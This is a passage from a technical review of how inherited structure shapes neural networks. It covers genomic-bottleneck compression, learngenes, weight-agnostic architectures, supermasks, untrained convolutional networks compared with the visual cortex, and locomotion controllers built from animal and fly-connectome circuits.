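A genome might also help with new tasks if compression keeps general features and discards task-specific ones. In the first test, however, weights from a g-network trained on MNIST digits did not help a p-network learn Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. The p-network learned somewhat more slowly than it did from random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers attribute this failure to both collections being simple enough to classify without learning anything general about images.

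Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked much better. Starting from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one, and a g-network gave the same benefit with 92 times fewer parameters. With only the first layer transferred, the g-network's version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the original weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers of an image network detect general features such as edges, while the last ones are specific to the categories it has learned, so inheriting the last layers can hinder learning when the task changes.

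In a third test, the team increased gravity by half for HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah. Even the compressed network ran badly at first, but it recovered within several hundred attempts. An uncompressed network that had been fully trained under normal gravity adapted much more slowly, because it first had to unlearn its odd ways of moving. The HalfCheetah learning curves average only four training runs.

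### Later weight generators

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) combines a g-network with repeated modules. The p-network receives a string of zeros and ones. In one task, it must determine whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones, for every n from 2 to N. In the other, it must determine whether the latest digit matches the one n steps earlier. Both tasks require memory and get harder as N grows.

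The p-network grew one module at a time. Each module had 20 to 80 neurons and handled one value of n. Once the network exceeded 98% accuracy, the team added a copy of the first module with the same internal wiring. The team had found in earlier work that the connections from one module to the next cannot be copies, so every module needed a new set. In one version the team trained these connections directly. In the other, a small g-network produced them from three inputs: the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module number.

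With direct training, the number of connections to learn grows in proportion to N and to the square of the module's size. A network of 80-neuron modules that handles N = 40 has 38 sets of 6,400 connections, or about 243,000. The g-network barely grows as N increases. Its size does grow faster than logarithmically with module size, however, because the team replaced each neuron's binary label with a short list of learned numbers.

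The generated connections were much more regular than those trained directly, with correlations between modules of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14. They were also more compressible. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns, needed two to six patterns to reconstruct the generated connections across the first 30 modules with 90% fidelity, but more than 20 for the directly trained ones.

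Networks with generated connections also tolerated random noise in their connections better, at least with modules of fewer than 60 neurons. This comparison is less certain because the team added noise of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, although their weights differed in scale. A given amount of noise does less damage to larger weights.

Some g-networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random initial weights, which mattered far less in direct training. Hamidi and colleagues also trained everything by backpropagation and left evolutionary methods to future work. The p-networks still had to learn their output connections, so the study measures how few parameters learning needs, not how well a network performs before any learning.

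*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grows its networks from a compact set of developmental instructions, which is closer to how an embryo develops. These networks were 8.4 times as likely to be competent at their task as randomly wired ones. Only 65 of the random networks were competent, and the random group's weights followed a different distribution, which could account for some of the gap. The study did not test other compact encodings such as HyperNEAT, so it is unclear whether growth itself helps or whether any compact description would do as well.

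### Learngenes

Zador points out that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy most or all of its weights, whereas an animal inherits only what its genome can encode. Researchers, largely at Southeast University in China, have tried to narrow this difference with methods that pass on a small part of a trained network, which they call a *learngene*. The learngene comes from a large *ancestry model* and initialises *descendant models* of various sizes (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Learngene Search Across Multiple Datasets for Building Variable-Sized Models*).

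The practical motive is that pre-trained networks come in a few fixed sizes, while a phone and a data centre need different ones. Early methods chose whole layers to pass on, for instance those that changed least as the ancestor learned a series of tasks. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *WAVE*, replaced layers with *weight templates*, small blocks of weights that fit together to fill matrices of different sizes:

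W = T₁ ⊗ S₁ + T₂ ⊗ S₂ + …

W is a weight matrix in the new network, each T is a template, and each S is a *scaler*, a very small matrix. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which in effect tiles the large matrix with copies of the template and multiplies each copy by one number from the scaler. For example, a 192 × 192 template and a 2 × 2 scaler produce a 384 × 384 matrix, so expanding 36,864 weights to 147,456 takes four new numbers.

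To make the templates, Feng and colleagues trained an auxiliary network, built entirely from templates and scalers, to imitate a larger pre-trained one. The training took 150 *epochs*, or passes through the ImageNet collection of photographs. For each new network size, they kept the templates fixed and trained only the scalers, a few thousand numbers, for about a sixth of an epoch. They then trained the new network in the ordinary way.

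Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Scale Barrier*, found a way to skip the first stage. They use a discrete cosine transform, somewhat as JPEG does with an image, to split a trained network's weights into slowly and rapidly varying components, and keep only the slow, low-frequency ones as the learngene. They fill a larger network by adding zeros for the missing high frequencies and transforming back, and a smaller one by discarding more frequencies before transforming back. This takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

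Shen and colleagues show that the low-frequency components barely change when a pre-trained network is adapted to new tasks, while the high-frequency ones change a lot. They take this as evidence that the low frequencies hold general knowledge. The reason is less clear for weights than for an image, where neighbouring pixels belong together. One could reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network does, but this would scramble the frequencies. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that weights lack the fixed spatial meaning of pixels, and suggest that training creates strong correlations between neurons.

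The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the smallest of the three network widths tested. The first three columns show networks after ten epochs of training, and the last shows networks trained from random weights for 150 epochs.

| Layers | Random weights | Low-frequency learngene | Weight templates | Random weights, 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.7% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 50.4% |
| 6 | 40.6% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 57.7% |
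| 8 | 43.7% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| 12 | 48.3% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 68.6% |

Both kinds of learngene give a large advantage over random weights after equal training. Feng and colleagues also report that ten epochs from templates beat 150 epochs from random weights, but this is true only of shallow networks. The templates do better in nine of the 15 combinations of depth and width, and at the largest width, 150 epochs from random weights do better from eight layers upwards.

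The reported 15-fold saving also leaves out the 150 epochs of training needed to make the templates. With the ten epochs of ordinary training that follow, a single new network takes 160 epochs, more than the 150 it would take without templates. The method saves training from the second network onwards, and 15 networks take about 300 epochs instead of 2,250, not counting the training of the original ancestor.

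Learngenes are also far larger, relative to the networks they initialise, than any genome. Feng and colleagues transferred 3.3% of the ancestor's parameters, but the ancestor was larger than the auxiliary network built from the templates. The templates have about 16.7% as many parameters as the auxiliary network, a six-fold compression. At the smallest width, the low-frequency learngene averages 2.2 million parameters for networks that average 4.0 million. Shuvaev and colleagues, by contrast, compressed their image networks at least 92-fold.

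Later work has concentrated on making learngenes more general. Shi and colleagues extract them from several collections of images, because learngenes from a single collection transfer less well to other tasks. In *Self-Supervised Weight Templates for Scalable Vision Model Initialization*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) train templates without labels by having a network fill in hidden parts of images. They force the templates through a narrow core, which they compare with Zador's bottleneck. Their networks scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher on image classification than the best competing method. Shen and colleagues also applied their method to language. A small version of the language model BERT that started from a low-frequency learngene averaged 64.6 on a standard set of language tests, compared with 53.3 for one trained from scratch.

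These comparisons mostly measure networks after some training, so they do not separate a better start from faster learning. The g-networks of Shuvaev and colleagues gave a better start but did not speed up learning on the original task. Learngenes might do either or both. To find out, researchers would have to test each network before its first training step and then compare the shapes of the learning curves.

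## What a network's architecture can do before its weights are trained

The small genomes of Shuvaev and colleagues store information about a task in a network's initial weights. Gaier and Ha tried to store it in the architecture alone, by searching for wiring that does a task almost regardless of the weights. Ordinary *neural architecture search* instead looks for networks that perform well after training, and Gaier and Ha write that in those networks "the weights are the solution".

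### A search that ignores the weights

Gaier and Ha judged architectures without training them by giving every connection in a network the same weight, which leaves only one number to vary. Drawing all the weights at random many times and averaging the scores would not work, because even a modest network has far too many combinations of values.

1. Create a population of minimal networks. These have no hidden units, and only some of the inputs connect to outputs.
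2. Test each network on the task six times, setting all its weights to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 in turn.
3. Rank the networks. In 80% of cases the ranking uses a network's average score and its number of connections, so the simpler of two equally good networks wins. In the other 20% it uses the average score and the best score at any single weight, which gives larger changes time to pay off.
4. Choose parents by drawing small groups at random and favouring the highest-ranked network in each.
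5. Make altered copies of the parents. A change can insert a unit into an existing connection, connect two unconnected units, or give a unit a different function. The ten available functions include a straight line, a step, a sine wave, a bell curve and a simple reversal of sign.
6. Return to step 2 with the new population.

Gaier and Ha tried the method on three simulated control tasks. In *swing-up*, a cart on a short track has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In the second, a two-legged body walks over randomly generated terrain. In the third, a car drives round a track using a top-down view. They compared the best network for each task with a conventional network from earlier work. The table gives average scores over 100 trials, and higher scores are better.

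| Task | Architecture | Each weight drawn separately | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Every weight trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up | Weight-agnostic | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole swing-up | Conventional | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Two-legged walking | Weight-agnostic | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Two-legged walking | Conventional | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car racing | Weight-agnostic | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
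| Car racing | Conventional | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The conventional networks did nothing useful until their weights were trained. With the best shared weight, the weight-agnostic networks balanced the pole after a few swings, walked inefficiently and drove wildly, cutting corners. Training every weight brought the two kinds to nearly the same level of performance.

The walking result is weaker than the others. With a random shared weight, the average score was 51 with a standard deviation of 108, so many attempts went badly. The network produced competent walking only after Gaier and Ha picked the best value of the weight, which takes few trials because there is only one number to adjust.

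The networks are small enough for a person to trace how they work. In the swing-up network, three sign-reversing units receive the cart's position, measured from the centre of the track, and push the cart back towards the centre. Another unit applies a bell curve to the pole's speed of rotation, so its output is strongest when the pole hangs still, and this output sets the cart moving. As the cart nears the edge, the centring signal slows it and the pole starts to swing. The faster the pole rotates, the weaker the bell-curve unit's push becomes, until the cart moves back sharply and swings the pole up. The behaviour depends on the opposition between these two signals, which remains when the weight they share changes.

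Gaier and Ha also evolved a network for handwritten digits, after shrinking the MNIST images to 16 × 16 pixels and straightening slanted digits. It had 1,849 connections. When all the connections shared one random weight, the network averaged 82.0% accuracy on the test digits, and with the best shared weight it reached 91.9%. A vote among several copies with different shared weights gave 91.6%. Training every weight individually raised accuracy to 94.2%. A linear classifier with thousands of trained weights gets 91.6%, and a convolutional network gets 99.3%.

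### What one shared weight hides

When Gaier and Ha drew each weight separately between −2 and 2, their networks failed at all three control tasks (first column of scores in the table). "Weight-agnostic" therefore means only that the networks are insensitive to the size of a weight that all connections share.

Gaier and Ha attribute the failure mainly to the signs of the weights. Changing a shared weight from positive to negative flips the sign of every connection at once, whereas drawing each weight separately makes about half of the connections positive and half negative at random. In the swing-up network, one wrong sign could make the signal that returns the cart to the centre drive it off the track instead.

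Gaier and Ha, who developed weight agnostic neural networks, first tried searching for architectures with each weight drawn separately at random, but could not make this work. Their simulated walkers started to walk when a bug in the code set all the weights to the same random value. This accident led to the final method, in which all connections share one weight value. Later they added random differences around the shared value in the swing-up task, and only very large differences did much harm.

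The search also has to select for networks that work across a range of weight values. When Gaier and Ha fixed all weights at 0.7 during the search, it ran faster and produced a better network, but that network failed completely when the weights were set to 0.6.

The architecture also does some of what weights normally do. A sign-reversing unit on a path has the same effect as a negative weight, so the search could choose signs without changing the weights.

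Animal circuits seem to tolerate variation in a similar way. The Matsuoka oscillator keeps alternating over a range of inhibition strengths, but it would stop if the inhibition became excitation. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets depends mostly on its type, so a genome can set the signs of connections by cell type and leave their strengths approximate. A network with consistent signs and approximate strengths is therefore a better model of a newborn's wiring than one in which every weight is random.

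### Random weights and evolved units

Pedersen and Risi (2023), in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*, made the opposite choice. They drew each weight separately, never changed it, and evolved the units. Their networks are fully connected, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and each unit has a small memory:

[output, new state] = tanh(M × [input, old state, 1])

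M is a matrix of six numbers for one unit, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Because the state feeds back at the next time step, the same input can produce different outputs at different times. A simpler version has no state and only two numbers per unit. Pedersen and Risi compared both versions with networks whose weights they evolved in the usual way. In the table, the number in brackets after each score is the number of evolved values or, for the weight-agnostic networks, the number of connections.

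| Network | Pole swing-up | Two-legged walking | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, evolved units with memory | 916 (1,259) | 295 (1,325) | 822 (5,218) |
| Random weights, evolved units without memory | 892 (396) | 239 (440) | 820 (1,686) |
| Small network, evolved weights | 805 (1,281) | 240 (1,396) | 798 (5,219) |
| Full-sized network, evolved weights | 922 (9,089) | 318 (11,716) | 752 (91,523) |
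| Weight-agnostic, best shared weight | 723 (52) | 261 (210) | 608 (245) |

Evolved units did about as well as evolved weights, usually with far fewer adjustable parameters. However, the scores come from the best of two or three runs, and the full-sized network may have raced poorly only because a population of 128 was too small to tune its 91,523 weights.

The two car-racing studies also processed images differently. Gaier and Ha passed the images through a separate network that had already learned to compress them to 16 numbers, so their result did not come from architecture alone. Pedersen and Risi used two convolutional layers with untrained random weights.

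Evolved units are strictly part of the architecture, but the six numbers in each unit are fitted over thousands of generations, so they are effectively trained parameters. They are also fitted to one particular draw of random weights, and there is no reason to expect the same units to work with another.

### Choosing connections is a form of training

A third approach keeps the random weights and standard units and changes only which connections are present. It grew out of work on pruning by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, who found that they could train a network, delete its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and successfully train the smaller network from there.

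Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, investigated why networks can still work well after some of their weights are deleted. Networks usually did worse when the researchers froze the deleted weights at their random starting values instead of at zero. Those weights had mostly been shrinking during training, so setting them to zero moved them roughly to where training was taking them. The researchers concluded that "masking is training", where masking means setting selected weights to zero.

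If so, deleting the right connections should give a random network some ability without changing the others. Zhou and colleagues trained a network, then returned it to its original random weights and kept only the connections whose weights had ended up large. This network classified nearly 40% of MNIST digits correctly, against 10% by chance. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also removed weights that had changed sign during training. When they replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. As in the weight-agnostic networks, the signs mattered more than the sizes. They called this kind of selection of connections a *supermask*.

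They then trained the mask directly by learning, for each connection, a probability of including it. This reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10, according to Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the element of chance held the method back, and replaced the probabilities with scores. Every connection has a random weight that never changes and a score that does. The network uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, for instance the top half. After each batch of images, the score s of the connection from unit u to unit v changes as follows:

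new s = s − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w

L is the network's error, I is the total input to unit v, Z is the output of unit u, w is the fixed weight and α sets the step size. ∂L/∂I gives the change in error when v's input rises slightly. If it is negative, more input to v would reduce the error, so the connection's score rises when Z × w is positive. Connections outside the current selection also get new scores, so they can be selected again.

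Ramanujan and colleagues show that such a swap reduces the error on the current images, provided the error changes smoothly. One connection into v displaces another only if its score has risen relative to the other's, which means its contribution Z × w pushes v's input further in the direction that reduces the error.

"What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" (Ramanujan et al., 2020) describes a subnetwork of a 50-layer network with extra-wide layers and random weights that matched a larger, fully trained 34-layer network on ImageNet. The paper gives a statistical explanation for why such a subnetwork exists. If a randomly chosen subnetwork is good enough with probability q, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. Even 100 connections have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰, so a very small q can be enough. This is only an intuition, because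 the subnetworks overlap and so are not independent.

Ramanujan and colleagues call these subnetworks "untrained", but only their weights are untrained. Finding one took 100 passes through the labelled images. A mask that keeps half of a network's million connections can hold about a million bits, all of which come from that search. Supermasks therefore show that training can work by selecting connections, but they are little evidence of what an architecture can do before the network is exposed to any data. Like other forms of pruning, they do not get around the genomic bottleneck.

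### What untrained convolutional networks provide

A convolutional network with random weights classifies images at chance. Its layout still affects how it responds to them.

Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky demonstrated an effect of architecture in 2018 with the *deep image prior*. They gave a random convolutional network a fixed input of noise and adjusted its weights to reproduce a single damaged photograph. The network reproduces the picture's edges and smooth areas before it reproduces the damage, so stopping partway gives a cleaned-up image. No other photograph is involved, so the preference for natural-looking images must come from the architecture. But the method does train the weights on that one image, and if it runs too long the network copies the damage too. The architecture affects what the network learns first, but does not enable it to restore images before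 training.

#### Units that respond to faces

Se-Bum Paik's laboratory, which later did the work on noise pre-training, made a stronger claim. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) showed pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces to AlexNet, a well-known image network, with random weights. About 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

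Chance could account for around 43 of the 250 face-selective units, because the threshold was a probability of 0.001 with no correction for the number of tests. Several checks support the view that the rest are selective for faces. The units also responded more to four new sets of faces, and less to upside-down or scrambled faces. Such units appeared across a forty-fold range in the spread of the random weights.

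Baek and colleagues describe the selectivity as innate and report that it lets the untrained network detect faces. But the detection relied on a separate classifier, which learned from labelled examples to tell faces from other pictures using the units' responses. The team also found units that favoured one of 39 other kinds of object out of 1,000, and objects with simple, distinctive shapes were more likely to have such units.

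Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used a stricter test, modelled on the one neuroscientists use to find face areas in the human brain. A unit had to prefer faces to every other category by a wide margin, and the preference had to hold for a second set of pictures. Trained networks of many kinds had units that passed, but none of 20 untrained networks did, whether the test was for faces, bodies or scenes. Some units in the untrained networks met a looser threshold, but their preferences did not reliably carry over to the second set of pictures.

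The two studies partly disagree because they set different thresholds. Random networks probably contain units with a weak statistical bias towards face-like patterns, which a trained classifier can use, but these units are well short of face detectors. Baek and colleagues' own results also show that training matters, since selectivity fell when they trained the network on images without faces and rose when they added faces.

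#### Similarity to the visual cortex

In 2025, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner reported that untrained convolutional networks can predict how the visual cortex of monkeys and humans responds to images if the networks have many channels and shrink the image from layer to layer. These two features helped much less in other architectures, including transformers.

Later work narrows this to the early stages of vision. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, found that trained and untrained networks resembled the human early visual cortex about equally. The untrained network was the closest match to the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Untrained networks were a much poorer match than trained ones to higher areas, which respond to whole objects.

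Even the match in V1 may be partly an artefact. Researchers often compare a network with a brain by listing how differently each responds to every pair of images and correlating the two lists. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), Nils Leutenegger used this method with brain scans of three people. The correlation was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one, but comparing the images by brightness alone gave 0.054. The difference between the networks disappeared when the test images had the same resolution as the training images.

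In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), Leutenegger then traced the untrained network's advantage to a step in the analysis. The advantage appears when researchers do not remove the response pattern that all images share. The comparison then mostly reflects how strongly each image activates V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. In scans of eight other people, removing the differences in overall strength reduced the advantage from 0.116 to −0.009.

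When Leutenegger instead fitted a model to predict V1 activity from the first layer of each network, the trained network did better than the untrained one for all eight. A simple measure of brightness and contrast did better than every network. This result is strong evidence against small untrained networks as models of V1. It is weaker evidence against Kazemian and colleagues' result, which depended on very wide networks, because Leutenegger's main networks had only 32 channels in the first layer.

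The similarities between untrained networks seem to come from the images as much as from the wiring. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) compared 20 networks of the same design with different random weights and found some response patterns in all of them. Natural images have regular statistics, and layers of random filters bring out the same patterns each time.

### Where the untrained skill comes from

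The weight-agnostic walker's skill came from millions of attempts at walking. Each search tested 480 networks in each of 2,048 generations, with six attempts per network, for a total of about 5.9 million attempts. Gaier and Ha ran the search nine times. Training all the weights of a finished network took 18.4 million attempts, from 3,000 rounds of 384 candidates with 16 attempts each. One search therefore used about a third as many attempts as this conventional training, and used them before the final network existed, in what Zador calls the outer loop.

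The precocial analogy holds well here. A calf has not practised walking on land before it first stands, and the walker's network has had no individual training apart from the choice of one weight. In both cases the skill is in the wiring, which was shaped by the successes and failures of predecessors. Gaier and Ha's search gave each network only a score, which makes it closer to natural selection than the method of Shuvaev and colleagues, who gave their small genome a target for every weight.

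The analogy is weaker for inheritance, because animals seem to inherit rough connection strengths as well as a layout. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (2024) describes the fruit fly's optic lobe, which processes signals from the eye, as a close biological match for a convolutional network. The lobe repeats the same circuit across a hexagonal grid. Flies reared in darkness show no detected change in the structure or function of the visual neurons that carry the lobe's output, and only subtle changes in behaviour, so visual experience can do little to set the connections. Spontaneous activity in the pupa may still help set them. A convolutional network with random weights has a similar layout but lacks the tuned connections, so it is a poor model of a newly emerged fly, which can already see.

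The two also differ in how the description grows with the size of the network. The walking network has 210 connections and fewer than 256 units, so 16 bits can identify both ends of a connection. The whole network, including the function of each unit, fits into about 4,200 bits, or half a kilobyte, which any genome could easily hold. But the search adds connections one at a time, without wiring rules, so the description gets longer with every connection, and a mammal's brain described this way would not fit in its genome.

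The method has not scaled far in its original form. Its largest published network is the digit classifier, which performs about as well as a linear classifier. Gaier and Ha did not expect to match convolutional networks, which engineers had refined for decades. Supermasks have been used on ImageNet, but finding them required training on its labels.

A closer successor, *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025), evolves convolutional architectures with random weights and selects those whose responses most resemble the brain's. These networks scored higher on brain similarity than networks trained to classify images. The search uses recordings of brain activity, so the architectures are again the product of an outer loop. The similarity scores also don't show whether the networks can do a task.

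Another recent method uses a fixed architecture, with no search. In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026), large language models wrote the weights of small image networks without any training on the task. The networks performed above chance on all six tasks from a standard collection of medical images, but worse than the same architecture trained on 256 labelled examples. The written weights took few distinct, rounded values and included textbook filters. The knowledge encoded in the weights, rather than in the architecture, came from the language models' own pre-training.

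## Animal-like control circuits in simulated bodies and robots

An automated search found the wiring for Gaier and Ha's walker. A designer can also copy wiring from an animal whose circuits biologists have mapped. Locomotion suits this approach because the circuits for swimming and walking are better known than most, and a body's speed and whether it falls are easy to measure.

Copying a circuit involves deciding which connections exist, which excite and which inhibit, which must share a weight, and which weights can change during training.

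### Swimming with four weights

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control* (Bhattasali, Zador and Engel, 2022) begins with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which swims by sending waves of bending from head to tail. Neurons that oscillate by themselves start the waves. B neurons sense how much the stretch of body in front of them is bent. They excite the muscles on the same side and, through D neurons, inhibit those on the other side, so each stretch repeats the bend of the one ahead.

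The simulated body was the Swimmer, a standard test in AI research with six rigid links and five motorised joints. Leaving out the terms for speed and steering, the controller for each joint is:

b₁ = f(p × previous joint's bend towards side 1)

b₂ = f(p × previous joint's bend towards side 2)

m₁ = f(s × b₁ + o × b₂)

m₂ = f(s × b₂ + o × b₁)

joint's acceleration = min(m₁, 1) − min(m₂, 1)

Here b stands for the B neurons and m for the muscles, and f replaces negative values with zero. The weights p and s must stay positive and o must stay negative. Suppose all three have size 1 and the previous joint bends by 0.5 towards side 1. Then b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is 0, so m₁ is 0.5 and m₂ is 0, and the joint accelerates towards side 1. The first joint has no joint ahead of it, so it takes its input from an oscillator through a fourth weight. All the joints share these four weights on both sides of the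 body, so the circuit has four weights instead of 30.

Before any training, the circuit swam far better than an untrained conventional network with 73,226 parameters. It also learned from much less data, though its final score was slightly lower, partly because its wide, worm-like waves swung the head away from the direction of travel, which the reward penalised. Conventional networks with as few as 74 parameters did much worse than the circuit, so having few parameters does not explain its success. The researchers could also add or remove joints without retraining the circuit, which swam better in longer bodies.

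They then removed one feature at a time. When the signs of the weights could vary, the circuit failed to learn in the time allowed. With the right signs but random weight sizes, it still learned but no longer performed well before training. The innate performance therefore came from the wiring and the initial weights together. When they put back all the missing connections, making the circuit an ordinary small network, it learned to swim about as well without fixed signs. A sparse circuit has few alternative routes for a signal, so a wrong sign does more harm there than in a dense network.

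### A spinal cord for a robot dog

No one has a complete wiring diagram for a mammal, as they do for the worm. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a four-part controller for a four-legged robot that copies connections between populations of neurons, using models based on cats and genetically modified mice.

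| Part | What it does | Set by the designers | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm generator | Alternates bending and straightening in each leg, and times the legs against one another | All connections and weights, tuned by hand | Nothing |
| Brainstem command | Sets speed and gait with one number | Its value for each task | Nothing |
| Pattern formation | Turns the rhythm into target positions for the joints | Signs and rough starting strengths | Exact strengths |
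| Sensory feedback | Shifts the rhythm according to leg position and load | Signs and rough strengths of known effects | Exact strengths, and all unknown connections, which start at zero |

The left and right legs share their learned weights. In the rhythm generator, each leg's flexor unit bursts by itself, while its extensor unit fires steadily unless inhibited. The researchers kept the brainstem command fixed because training otherwise tended to produce bounding, the fastest gait, even when the task was to go slowly.

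The researchers trained the controller in simulation to walk at 0.5 metres per second and run at 1 metre per second, on flat and bumpy ground. It had 92 parameters when in use, compared with 79,372 for the conventional network. During training it had 708, because a mathematical trick temporarily expands the weights. Before training, the circuit scored well above the conventional network. When running on bumpy ground, it reached its best performance about 8 million time steps earlier than the conventional network did. On flat ground the conventional network ended slightly ahead, which the researchers attribute to its freedom to exploit quirks of the simulator.

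The scores also did not reflect differences in how the bodies moved. Of three conventional networks trained to walk on flat ground, one walked well, one limped and one shuffled along the floor. The circuit's gaits were more consistent.

The team then put both controllers on a real Unitree A1 robot, without adjusting them to it. The conventional network fell immediately in every attempt, while the circuit walked in most. The test was harder on the conventional network than normal practice would be, because engineers usually vary the simulated physics during training to prepare a network for a real robot, and the team deliberately did little of this. The circuit didn't need that preparation here, but the test doesn't show that a conventional network needs a circuit to walk.

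An untrained copy of the circuit kept the robot upright and produced slight walking movements with very small steps. A newborn piglet walks better than this. The inherited part of the robot's circuit supplies the rhythm and balance of its gait, but most of the gait's strength comes from the learned connections.

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to a simulated rat with 38 independently driven movements, 31 of them controlled by the circuit. The joints in a rat's legs need to move slightly out of step with one another, so the team added delayed copies of the rhythm and more layers of feedback. A single model, trained without imitating recordings of real rats, moved at different speeds and changed gait between them. Switching off particular cell types in the model reproduced gait changes known from animal experiments.

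### Wiring drawn from a table of probabilities

People chose the connections in these controllers one by one. A genome has to specify connections more compactly, for instance by setting how likely neurons of one type are to connect to neurons of another. *Structure induces computational function in networks with diverse types of spiking neurons* (Stöckl, Lang and Maass, 2021) tested whether such probabilities are enough, using networks of *spiking* units, which communicate by brief pulses, as most neurons do.

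1. Choose a number of neuron types and the share of the network that belongs to each.
2. Make a table with the probability of a connection between every pair of types. The probability falls with the distance between two neurons.
3. Place the neurons on a flat sheet and draw eight times for each pair. The number of successful draws sets the strength of the connection, which three overall scaling factors then adjust.
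4. Test the resulting network on the task, and change the table by simulated evolution to improve the score.

The walking task used a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight joints, whose sensory signals reached the network 60 milliseconds late. A table of 635 numbers describing 15 types of neuron was enough to produce 250-neuron networks that walked without training. Listing every weight individually would have taken 114,500 numbers. The ant still walked, though more slowly, after the researchers deleted 30% of the neurons at random.

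This method is closer to the way a genome specifies a brain than the weight-agnostic networks were. Gaier and Ha's walker failed when they drew each weight separately. Here every individual connection is random, but the network still works because the solution lies in the average connectivity between neuron types. Sibling animals could likewise differ in their individual connections and all be able to stand. The method works only with a substantial number of neuron types, which Stöckl and colleagues offer as a reason why brains have so many.

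Tables of this kind may leave out some of a brain's structure. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, also propose describing the cortex by connection rules between cell types and searching for such rules automatically. But they point out that cells of the same type in one area can send fibres to different sets of other areas, so a cell's type does not fully determine its connections.

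### The fly's nerve cord as a controller

The fruit fly is the only animal with legs in which researchers have mapped the connections of the nervous system almost completely. Its ventral nerve cord functions roughly like a spinal cord. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated the 4,604 neurons in the nerve cord that control the front legs. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and did not train the model.

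A connectome does not record everything a simulation needs. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, notes that modellers must use the predicted neurotransmitter to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits, and the synapse count to infer its strength. Pugliese and colleagues also had to guess each neuron's physical properties, so they drew these at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation many times.

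The researchers applied a constant signal to each of 933 neurons that descend from the brain, one at a time. Only 37 produced strongly rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons. One of the strongest was DNg100, which was already known to start walking in living flies. The researchers then silenced neurons one by one, keeping each change only if the rhythm persisted. In 62% of runs on one connectome, the same three neurons remained. The first excites the second, the second excites an inhibitory third, and the third silences the other two after a short delay. When the third stops firing, the cycle starts again.

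This differs from the half-centre, in which two groups inhibit each other. Rune Berg, a neuroscientist at the University of Copenhagen, called the absence of mutual inhibition "a bit surprising" in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). A separate team traced a circuit of five neurons that shares one cell with the group of three and inhibits its counterpart on the opposite side of the body. The simulated circuit produced no left-right coordination, which the traced circuit may help provide. It is unclear whether either finding applies to mammals.

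The wiring produced the rhythm without any learning or fine-tuning, which is the important result for the newborn question. Adding random noise of up to 10% to the connection strengths did not stop the rhythm.

### Whether shuffled wiring does as well

A rhythm from real wiring is weak evidence that the specific wiring matters if scrambled wiring would produce one too. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, tested this on the nerve cords of two male flies, each with over 10,000 neurons. They compared each nerve cord with at least 30 rewired networks, some of which kept every neuron's number of connections. They tried the same 132 combinations of three overall settings on every network, real or rewired.

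Many rewired networks were more rhythmic than the real ones, but the real wiring was better at making opposing muscles alternate. The team scored alternation by correlating the activity of the motor neurons that straighten a joint with that of the neurons that bend it, reversing the sign, and averaging over 20 pairs, counting any pair that was not clearly active as zero. Perfect alternation in every pair would score 1. The two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and their rewired versions scored at most 0.15 and 0.09.

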